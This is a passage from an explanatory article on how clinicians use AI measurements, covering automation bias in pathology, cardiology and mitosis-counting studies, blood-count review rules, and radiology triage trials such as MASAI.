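Overall, the average error fell from about 14.4 points to 12.0. Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a minimum some laboratories require for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

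Both results can be true because average error depends on distance, while the threshold depends only on which side a number is on. Suppose an expert always settles halfway between the first estimate and the AI's:

| | True value | First estimate | AI | Final estimate | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 60% | 80% | 64% | 72% | 20 | 12 |
| Sample B | 28% | 30% | 16% | 23% | 2 | 5 |

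The average error falls from 11 points to 8.5, so a study that reports only average error would count this as a success. But the large improvement on sample A changes nothing for the patient, since both estimates are far above 25%, while the slightly larger error on sample B could stop the laboratory from running a test.

The balance of 38 to 29 is close enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that the AI made the experts worse at sorting samples. But the improvement of two and a half points brought no visible gain at the threshold. With a more accurate AI, or fewer samples near 25%, the balance would be different.

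Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 wrong changes by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of 7%, and cite a review that found 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. This rate understates the risk because in many of the 560 cases the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so this kind of error could not have occurred. It may also overstate the risk because the experts never repeated the task without the AI, and someone who estimates 27% one week may well say 23% two weeks later without any prompting.

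Wrong changes were equally common with and without the countdown, with 19 in each condition. But the countdown seemed to make them worse, since the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 points without it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the experts also moved further towards the AI's wrong number in these cases when they were short of time. With so few cases, both differences are uncertain.

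### How much weight the AI's number gets

Researchers measure the pull of a number with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first says 40%, sees the AI's 20% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means they fully adopted its estimate. A pathologist who moves away from the AI's estimate, from 40% to 44%, has a weight of −0.2. The weight is undefined when the first estimate and the AI's are the same.

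To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a version based on distances:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

The average was 0.51. A drawback of this version is that it counts even movement away from the AI's estimate as reliance. For example, if the expert's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 50% and the expert's final answer is 30%, the formula gives 10 / (20 + 10) = 0.33.

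A statistical model of all the final estimates avoids that problem. It gave the experts' first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's number a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. By comparison, people typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. General practitioners who used a program to assess cancer risk moved about 54% of the way.

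A weight near one half isn't a mistake in itself, since the AI was closer to the truth than the expert in 297 of 531 cases. The difficulty lies in telling the good numbers from the bad ones. The experts could do this to some extent:

| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

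The clinicians trusted the AI much less when it was the worse of the two, but they still gave it an average weight of 0.30 when they would have done better to ignore it.

These weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence, again because nobody repeated the task without it. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a spread of 20 points, and the expert and the AI each make independent errors with a spread of 15. Even if the expert never saw the AI's number, their second estimate would appear to give it a weight of 0.39, because both depend on the true percentage. Experts tend to repeat their own errors, which would lower that figure, but measuring by how much would require a second unaided round. The Swiss pathologists' shift on image 9, from one side of the truth to the other, is better evidence that the AI's number itself influences experts' estimates.

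Experience appeared to reduce reliance on the AI in one study but not in the other. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so experts with more than 15 years relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five. But only two of the 28 experts had under five years of experience. Frei and colleagues, with 69 pathologists, found no significant link between experience and how much people changed their scores. People who rely less on an AI also benefit less from it when it is right.

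Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimate relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident in their aided estimate had relied on it more. Confidence may have led them to follow the AI, or following it may have made them more confident.

### When the AI shares the reader's mistake

An AI that contradicts a pathologist gives them a reason to look again, which is lost when the AI makes the same mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using data from the same 28 experts. They took aided estimates that were wrong by more than 5 points and followed an equally flawed first estimate, then grouped them by whether the AI's number had been within 15 points of the expert's own.

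When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final answer, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two estimates were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. If 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, an expert who first estimated 45% and then sees the AI's estimate of 42% will probably settle near 42% and feel more confident in it.

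Rosbach and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. But the experts may have behaved reasonably and been unlucky. Two estimates that agree are usually more likely to be right than two that conflict, so agreement should raise confidence unless the expert and the AI tend to make the same errors.

The selection of cases also weakens the comparison. In the group where the AI agreed with the expert, the researchers kept only cases where the expert, the AI and the final answer all erred in the same direction. This excludes cases where an expert saw a wrong number close to their own and still corrected the mistake. The group contained 78 estimates. When the two numbers are close together, it is also hard to tell how much each one influenced the final answer.

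Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more overall, but their acceptance of its number was less closely tied to whether it agreed with them. This may be because people in a hurry follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

### A blinded trial in cardiology

Cardiologists often start from somebody else's number. In many hospitals a sonographer, the specialist who performs heart ultrasound, makes a first measurement of the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat:

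ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the beat) / volume when full.

A heart chamber that contracts from 120 ml to 54 ml has an ejection fraction of 55%. The sonographer traces the chamber's inner wall, software calculates the volumes, and a cardiologist reviews the tracing and can redraw it.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 3,495 existing scans from a Los Angeles hospital to a first tracing by either an AI or one of 25 sonographers. Ten cardiologists then made the final assessment without knowing who had done the tracing. When asked to guess, they were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest.

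| | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final result more than 5 points from the first | 16.8% of scans | 27.2% of scans |
| Average distance between first and final result | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Average distance between final result and an earlier cardiologist's report | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Scans that crossed 35% between first and final result | 1.3% | 3.1% |

An ejection fraction of 35% is a common cutoff for considering an implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. If the cardiologist was right, fewer crossings of that cutoff mean fewer patients whose first result would have pointed to the wrong treatment category. The AI also saved the sonographers' tracing time, a median of about two minutes, and cardiologists took a median of 54 seconds to review its tracings, compared with 64 seconds for the sonographers'.

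A cardiologist who leaves a number alone may have checked it and agreed, or may have deferred to it. The blinding deals with part of this problem, because the cardiologists mostly could not tell the two kinds of tracing apart and so had little chance to trust one more because it came from a machine. They found less to correct in the AI's work. But we cannot tell from this design how often they agreed and how often they deferred in either group.

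He and colleagues see signs of anchoring in both. The cardiologists' final results differed by about 3 or 4 points from the number they were shown, and by 6 or 7 points from the number a cardiologist had reported when the patient was originally scanned. Anchoring may not explain all of that gap, because the final result started from the same tracing and heartbeat as the number shown, while the earlier report may have used different ones. The comparison with the earlier report still favours the AI, and the cardiologists had not seen that report's number, so they could not have anchored on it. But this comparison tests whether doctors agree, not whether they are right, and the earlier cardiologist had probably started from a sonographer's tracing too.

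The AI's advantage disappeared on poor-quality scans, where cardiologists changed its results by an average of 4.2 points and the sonographers' by 4.3. The trial had already excluded 274 scans on which a sonographer could not trace the chamber.

Later work has mostly tested the measurements, not the people who use them. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, an August 2026 review, presents the trial alongside a validation study of 602 scans, in which a program measured 23 features of the heart. The review reports that the program disagreed less with any one human reader than the three readers disagreed among themselves. In *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time*, Sun, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave 40 scans separately to a sonographer and an AI and compared both with a cardiologist's reference. Neither result shows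 whether a cardiologist would notice when such a program is wrong.

### Counting dividing cells with help

In the experiments on tumour cell percentage, the program counted the cells and the pathologist decided how to use the total. In *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility* (Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues, 2021), the pathologists did the counting, with help from a program. Twenty-three veterinary pathologists counted mitotic figures in 50 skin tumours from dogs, three times over. In the first round they worked alone and chose the area of each tumour that they thought had the most mitotic figures. In the second, the program chose the area. In the third, it also boxed each likely mitotic figure and each lookalike, with a confidence value, and the pathologists clicked on the cells they wanted to count.

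For 40 of the tumours, the researchers created a reference standard by removing the dyes from the same slide and applying a stain that marks dividing cells. A count of five or more dividing cells in 2.37 mm² suggests a worse outlook.

| Help from the program | ICC | Tumours on the correct side of the cutoff | Mitotic figures found | Marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 76% | – | – |
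| Area chosen | 0.81 | 87% | 62% | 80% |
| Area chosen and cells boxed | 0.92 | 92% | 76% | 83% |
| Program alone | – | 95% | 81% | 84% |

Having the program choose the area accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in sorting tumours. When the pathologists chose for themselves, they picked widely scattered areas and often missed the one with the most figures. In 151 cases, a pathologist had counted more figures in a self-chosen area than in the program's, and the researchers could check both areas with the stain. The stain showed more figures in the program's area in 146 of those cases.

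Boxing the cells mainly helped the pathologists miss fewer mitotic figures. Missed figures fell by 38%, but false marks fell by only 4%, and 14 of the 23 pathologists made more false marks than before. *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses* describes a similar experiment in which 24 readers examined human breast cancer. Twenty-one of them found more mitotic figures with AI support, but only 13 made fewer false marks. A box evidently prompts people to look at a cell they would have passed over, but does less to stop them from accepting a lookalike.

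The improvement did not extend to tumours with low counts. Only four of the 40 tumours had a true count below five, and the pathologists' accuracy on those fell from 75% without help to 50% with it. The program also got two of the four wrong. Accuracy had already fallen to 50% in the second round, when the pathologists saw the program's area but none of its marks, so the boxes are unlikely to be the cause. Four tumours are too few to show how help affects cases with low counts, which are more common in practice than in this study.

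Bertram and colleagues also excluded the failures that a pathologist would have spotted most easily. They started with 70 tumours and left out seven in which the program placed the busiest area outside the tumour, usually because it had found dividing cells in normal skin or hair follicles. In the remaining cases, the pathologists could not move the program's box, even if they disagreed with it. A pathologist in a clinic could reject a box drawn around a hair follicle, so the study did not measure the kind of recognition at which people are best. Including those seven tumours would probably have reduced the program's lead over the pathologists it helped.

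### What might reduce the pull

More time is the only remedy that the tumour cell experiments tested directly. Rosbach and colleagues measured a reliance of 0.54 with a ten-second countdown and 0.48 with no time limit. Wrong changes were just as frequent without the countdown, so extra time may limit the size of these errors without preventing them. In a busy laboratory, though, pathologists feel pressure more from the slides still waiting than from a clock on each one.

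Participants in both tumour cell experiments committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, as many people would suggest, but they still shifted their estimates towards the AI's number. They could not see their first answers when they gave the second, and some in the Swiss study said they would have liked to compare the two. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's number from the start, so we can't tell from them whether estimating first reduces the AI's influence.

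Recording the expert's first estimate would show the laboratory when the expert and the AI disagree. In all 67 cases where the expert's estimate crossed the 25% threshold, the expert and the AI had started on opposite sides of it. A laboratory that counted the cells by hand whenever this happened would have caught all 38 wrong changes and kept the 29 right ones. It would also have counted some samples for which the expert was right and would not have changed the estimate. Nobody in these experiments tried such a rule, and it would miss any sample that the expert and the AI both placed on the same wrong side. A recorded first estimate would also let the laboratory combine the two numbers with fixed weights, instead of leaving the clinician to decide how to weigh them each time.

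Both tumour cell experiments showed pathologists the marked cells as well as the percentage, which should let them see why a number is wrong, but this was not enough. In image 2 of the Swiss study, the dots showed tumour cells that the program had labelled as something else, yet none of the 69 pathologists gave a final answer above 50%. Perhaps few of them checked the dots closely. Some asked for dots that were easier to see, or for a line around the tumour. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the explanations on their screen, which included an example of a cell that the AI had classed as typical of each type, may have increased trust in the AI. No group saw the percentage alone, so the effect of the marks is unknown.

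The mitosis study comes closer to a test, because the pathologists counted the same areas with and without boxes. Agreement and accuracy both rose with the boxes, though everyone did the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. Showing boxes has a clear advantage over showing only a percentage, because the pathologist makes a qualitative judgement about each cell and the total follows from those judgements. This is practical for the few dozen mitotic figures in a typical area. A tumour cell percentage depends on far more cells than anyone could click on, so a pathologist can only check the marks in places, for example along the tumour's border or where immune cells are dense.

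In heart ultrasound, a cardiologist who disagrees with an ejection fraction can move the traced wall, and the software recalculates the number. Checking one outline takes less than a minute. But He and colleagues saw signs of anchoring even when cardiologists could see the outline.

The AI in the 28-expert study failed mostly because it had been trained on one collection of images and was then used on two others with different staining and tissue. A program could compare each new image with its training data and warn the user when the two differ, but none of these experiments tested such a warning. The confidence values in the mitosis study came closest. In a survey afterwards, 20 of 21 pathologists said the values had influenced them, mostly when they were unsure about a cell. But the same program produces the confidence values, so they too may be unreliable on unfamiliar images. The vision-language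 model, for example, reported as much confidence in its wrong findings on brain scans as in its right ones.

A warning would help only if it changed how much weight people gave to the number. In the earlier example, sample B had a true value of 28%, a first estimate of 30% and an AI figure of 16%. Cutting the AI's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would move the final answer from 23% to 28.6%, back on the correct side of the threshold. The same warning would do harm on an image that the AI had read correctly. If the true value were 35%, the first estimate 50% and the AI's figure 34%, the same cut in weight would move the final answer from 42% to 48.4%, further from the truth.

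Rosbach and colleagues also propose training clinicians to recognise cognitive biases and using "cognitive forcing", which means building steps into the software that make people reason through a decision before they confirm it. They have not tested either remedy, and forced steps take time, which the hurried pathologists did not have.

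## Ways of dividing the work in clinics

The blood count is the oldest working example of separating measurement from judgement. A machine counts the red cells, white cells and platelets in a sample and sorts the white cells into types. A person looks at the cells under a microscope only when the result meets a written criterion for review.

### Counting cells without seeing them

Wallace Coulter patented the first automated method for counting blood cells in 1953. As *Platelet Counting* explains, the machine runs a constant current through a small hole and passes diluted blood through it. Each cell disturbs the current and produces a pulse. The number of pulses in a known volume gives the concentration of cells, and the height of each pulse gives the size of the cell.

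A Coulter counter does not have to find cells in an image, the step where software for tissue slides makes most of its errors. But it had trouble telling particles apart, and at first it could not count platelets in whole blood because the far more numerous red cells interfered. In the 1970s manufacturers solved this by focusing the stream of cells and analysing the shape of each pulse.

Later models also sorted white cells. *Evaluation of the Coulter Counter S-Plus VI* (Banfi, Pontillo and colleagues, 1988) compared one machine's sorting into three types with counts by eye. It found discrepancies in 2.5% of 2,271 routine samples, and the machine cut costs, largely by saving labour. Machines also reduce sampling error. If 3% of white cells are of some type, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for a person who classifies 100 cells and 0.17 for a machine that counts 10,000.

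But a pulse shows little about what a cell looks like. To find leukaemia cells (blasts), malaria parasites or broken red cells, a technologist spreads a drop of blood on a slide, stains it and examines the smear under a microscope.

### The rules for examining a smear

ISLH's *Consensus Guidelines*, from the International Society for Laboratory Hematology, contain 41 rules for what to do after an automated count. Experts agreed on them at a meeting funded by Beckman Coulter, which makes the machines. These are typical:

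| Reason for the rule | Example | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| A number is out of range | First platelet count below 100,000 or above 1,000,000 per microlitre | Examine a smear |
| A number has changed | Platelet count differs from the patient's last one by more than the laboratory's limit | Examine a smear |
| The machine suspects abnormal cells | First warning of possible blasts | Examine a smear |
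| The machine could not sort the white cells | Missing or incomplete result | Sort them by eye and examine the smear |
| The count is too high for the machine to measure accurately | White cells above its tested range | Dilute the sample and run it again |
| The patient is a newborn | First sample | Examine a smear |

Many of the rules apply only to a patient's first sample. Once someone has confirmed blasts, a further warning leads to another review if the white-cell count has risen by more than the laboratory's limit.

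Fifteen laboratories tested the rules on 13,298 samples and examined a smear from every one, so they could count what the rules missed. The rules flagged 3,959 samples (30%), of which 1,483 had an abnormal smear. They missed 386 others, about a fifth of all the abnormal smears. Not all of these would have affected treatment, since the definition of "abnormal" included moderate changes in the appearance of cells. ISLH advises laboratories to test each rule on their own patients before using it.

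Malaria shows why local testing matters. In *Assessment of International Consensus Group for Haematology smear review rules* (2018), Vaughan, Alli and colleagues applied the rules to 153 samples containing malaria parasites in Johannesburg. The rules flagged every patient with severe malaria but did not flag 21 samples, most of which had haemoglobin and platelet levels that gave little cause for concern. Finding such cases depends on someone suspecting malaria, for example because the patient has travelled, and asking for a smear.

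Laboratories set their own limits for smear review. MercyOne's *CBC Diagnostic Flowchart* (2025), from an American hospital group, calls for a review if more than 10% of white cells are eosinophils, whereas the ISLH rule uses their absolute number. In the hospital laboratory described in *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory*, software released 88.3% of white-cell results without human review. Technologists examined slides for 8.9% and referred 1.5% to a specialist.

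### Numbers that need no second look

*Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists* (Brown, Simonds and Mosse, 2026) examines the last stage of this process at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Its figures imply that, for every 100,000 blood counts, technologists examined about 4,600 smears and passed about 180 to a pathologist. In 89% of 1,782 such referrals, the pathologist added nothing to the technologist's interpretation.

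The usefulness of a referral depended on its reason:

| Reason for referral | Referrals | Pathologist changed or added something |
|---|---|---|
| Low white-cell count, or low or high platelet count | 374 | 0% |
| Blasts | 443 | 11% |
| Large abnormal cells | 59 | 47% |
| Other, including technologist unsure | 263 | 32% |

When technologists referred a smear because they could not classify a cell, pathologists changed or added something 77% of the time. When the only reason for referral was an abnormal number, pathologists made no changes in 374 reviews, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. A technologist had already examined each smear, so the result does not show that a low platelet count needs no human review.

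In June 2025 the laboratory dropped the three rules based on those counts. Referrals fell by 17%, and the pathologist changed or added something in 16% of them, up from 7%. Brown and colleagues could not measure how many abnormal smears the new rules missed.

Machines have made less progress in recognising unusual cells on a smear. *Red and white blood cell morphology characterization and hands-on time analysis* used 291 smears to test an analyser that photographs and classifies cells. The analyser did well with some red-cell shapes, but it flagged broken red cells on about 90% of the smears where people saw no significant number of them. It also missed at least two-thirds of the smears with teardrop-shaped cells.

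The division of work in blood counting has probably lasted because the machine measures something physical and can often flag a failed measurement. Laboratories can also check the rules against a full human review and change any that perform badly. Technologists can refer a smear for a reason not on the list, and at Vanderbilt these referrals were among the most useful.

### Fitts's list and the work that remains

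In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. The blood count follows this division closely, and Bankhead's contrast between pathologists and software is a modern version of it.

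In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised lists that divide tasks into those "men are better at" and those "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). They objected to the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the others unchanged. Automation creates new work, such as supervising the machine, and changes what people need to be good at.

In the ISLH test of the smear rules, 14% of all samples had an abnormal smear, compared with 37% of flagged samples. A technologist who examines only flagged smears therefore sees a smaller proportion of normal ones for comparison. Several rules also create tasks that exist only because of the machine, such as checking for a clot that could have distorted the count.

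A list of strengths can also go out of date. Fitts assigned pattern recognition to people, but image classifiers now match average specialists at detecting prostate cancer on MRI. A hospital would need to compare people and software again for each task and each new program, and then study how staff work with the program.

### Who acts first and who can overrule

Current designs in medical imaging differ in who sees the image first and in who can correct whom:

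| Design | First step | Who can overrule | Where errors can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person outlines, machine counts | Person chooses the region | Person, after seeing the marks and the result | Wrong outline, or wrongly classified cells that the person does not notice |
| Machine measures, person confirms | Machine produces a number | Person | Wrong number that the person accepts |
| Machine sorts cases by risk | Machine scores every case | Person, but only in cases they read | Disease in a case that gets a low score |
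| Machine as independent extra reader | Person and machine read separately | A group of readers | The group dismisses a correct warning |

For a Ki-67 index, a pathologist outlines the invasive tumour, the program counts the nuclei inside the outline, and the pathologist checks the program's marks. If pathologists can redraw the outline after seeing the result, they might adjust it until the number looks right. A laboratory could prevent this by recording the first outline and requiring a reason for any change.

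When the machine measures first, the person starts from its number. The heart ultrasound trial used this design, as does the liver biopsy tool AIM-NASH, which proposes scores for a pathologist to accept or reject. This takes less time than outlining by hand, but the machine's number may anchor the person's judgement.

Sorting by risk is a form of case allocation. The program's risk score may determine how many people read an image, who reads it first, or whether anyone reads it at all. If low-risk cases go unread, nobody can correct a wrong score. Learned deferral allocates cases using a rule derived from past ones.

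Using AI as an independent extra reader keeps its result from anchoring the radiologists' first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design adds work, whereas the others are meant to reduce it.

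### The case for separate roles

In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for giving radiologists and AI separate responsibilities. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they reasoned that when both do the same task, radiologists may trust the AI too much (automation bias) or ignore its good advice (automation neglect), so adding AI does not always improve results.

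They propose three models, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes:

- **AI first:** AI does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist begins the diagnosis, and AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

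A hospital could divide the work differently at different times. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have the doctor read them first when teaching trainees.

The disappointing average results that Vaccaro and colleagues found for joint decisions support this argument. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some did meaningfully worse with AI than without it. Experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit.

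That evidence shows a problem with joint decisions, but it does not show that separate roles solve it. The few experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review that assigned separate steps in advance were inconclusive. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes in clinics. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use these tools.

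The roles may not stay separate either. In the AI-first model, the radiologist reads the scan after seeing what the AI chose from the patient's records, and a missing record could mislead them as much as a wrong number. In the doctor-first model, someone has to check the AI's report. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that the boundaries between the models will often blur.

Accountability is harder to divide than work. Beger and colleagues, one of whom works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, wrote three forecasts of the radiologist's job in 2035. In all three, a radiologist remains accountable for what the AI produces. The researchers ask what happens when a radiologist signs a report containing an AI error they could not reasonably have caught. Under case allocation, the error might concern a scan that no radiologist opened.

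### Sorting mammograms by risk

The largest body of trial evidence for dividing cases comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an image classifier called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

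Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

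| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less clear. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept a rate up to 20% higher as "non-inferior", so the upper limit of 18% met their standard only narrowly. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer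 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. The AI group could also have had more cancers by chance. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits earlier detection. Later screening rounds would help show how much the women benefited.

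The MASAI trial is evidence for dividing cases by risk. It did not test whether machines should measure while people judge, because the AI and the radiologists did the same qualitative task of looking for cancer. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting cases from the effect of highlighting suspicious areas. Every mammogram had at least one human reader, so the result does not support letting AI clear mammograms on its own.

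*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a Norwegian study of that step, which used old records of 30,724 examinations with a three-dimensional form of mammography. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The researchers could not observe how radiologists would behave if they saw only high-risk examinations.

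AI can also select high-risk patients for an additional examination. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that invited women with a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned the women who agreed to take part to either MRI or no MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than fivefold lower in the MRI group. Because every participant had a high AI score, the trial measures the benefit of MRI for these women, but not whether another way of choosing women for MRI would have worked as well.

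England began a much larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 sites (The Citizen, same title, 2026).

### When radiologists overrule the AI

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied how radiologists in an American hospital system used an AI program that detects such clots on CT scans. The program moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist an image with the suspected clot highlighted. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the program rarely affected what they read first.

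In the 53,880 scans with an AI result, radiologists overruled the AI almost equally often in each direction. They rejected a suspected clot about 940 times and diagnosed one that the AI had not flagged about 850 times. Because the AI called only about 11% of scans positive, they rejected a larger share of its positive results (an average of 16%) than of its negative ones (3%). This difference may not mean that they trusted negative results more.

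The share of the AI's positive results that radiologists rejected fell from nearly 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second, then levelled off. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully; the data are not enough to tell which. Radiologists also differed widely, and some still rejected about half of the AI's positive results after five years.

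Follow-up scans give some indication of who was right. Of 35,896 patients with a first scan read with AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. (A note to one of the paper's charts gives 4,095, but the text uses the smaller number throughout.) The second scans after a disagreement showed the following:

| Second scan | First scan: only the radiologist saw a clot | First scan: only the AI saw a clot |
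|---|---|---|
| Both saw no clot | 54% | 65% |
| Both saw a clot | 15% | 31% |
| Only the radiologist saw a clot | 31% | 4% |
| Only the AI saw a clot | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of just 48 and 26 patients. They also don't measure how often the radiologist or the AI was wrong on the first scan. A patient diagnosed with a clot normally receives blood thinners, so the clot may be gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second in only 36% of cases. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's warning, a clot on the second scan could be one the radiologist missed or a new one. Doctors also ordered the second scans for a reason, so the patients were not a representative sample.

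Radiologists diagnosed a clot on about the same share of scans before and after the AI arrived (10.1% and 10.3%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as unchanged, but in their figures, deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, or about five standard errors. Deaths within a year were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.8%. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a higher share of emergency scans, so the AI need not have caused the rise, but comparing the two periods cannot show that it was safe either.

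### Skill, training and time

If a machine takes over part of a task, people may become worse at doing it themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four centres in Poland, where experienced doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The study included only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

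The fall is too large to explain easily by chance, but the study was observational. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies after introducing the AI, including those done with it. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. They may also have got used to waiting for the AI's prompts without losing the ability to find adenomas, in which case their performance might recover quickly.

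The Polish doctors were using AI for recognition. If software took over counting, pathologists would get less practice at estimating percentages by eye, which they already do poorly. Losing the ability to tell when a count is wrong would matter more. Laboratories would still need people who can count cells carefully by hand to test the software.

Trainees face the different risk of never acquiring a skill that the machine performs for them, which Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. A junior pathologist who counts 400 nuclei decides 400 times whether a cell is tumour and whether it is brown, so counting is also practice in recognition. Beger and colleagues add "mis-skilling", in which trainees pick up the AI's mistakes, and consider it an open question whether any of these problems will affect radiology training.

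Wu suggests that trainees interpret an image before they see the AI's answer, then compare the two. For cell counting, a trainee could mark 100 nuclei and then review each disagreement with the program's marks. Trainees would still get practice in recognition without having to do every routine count. Wu also recommends showing trainees cases that the AI got wrong.

Checking the program's marks takes time too. Suppose that, instead of spending nearly seven minutes counting 400 nuclei, a pathologist spends one minute checking the program's marks and recounts one sample in ten by hand. The average time per sample falls to about 1.7 minutes. If the pathologist checked every mark at the same speed as counting, the program would save no time. The saving therefore depends on how many marks a pathologist can safely leave unchecked.

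Someone also has to monitor the program, and Beger and colleagues report that most radiology departments lack the staff and systems to do this properly. Updates make monitoring more important because they can change the scores. In a comparison of two versions of Transpara, the older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital following MASAI's rules would change which women had a second radiologist read their mammogram just by installing the newer version.

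## Approving and checking numbers that clinicians cannot verify by eye

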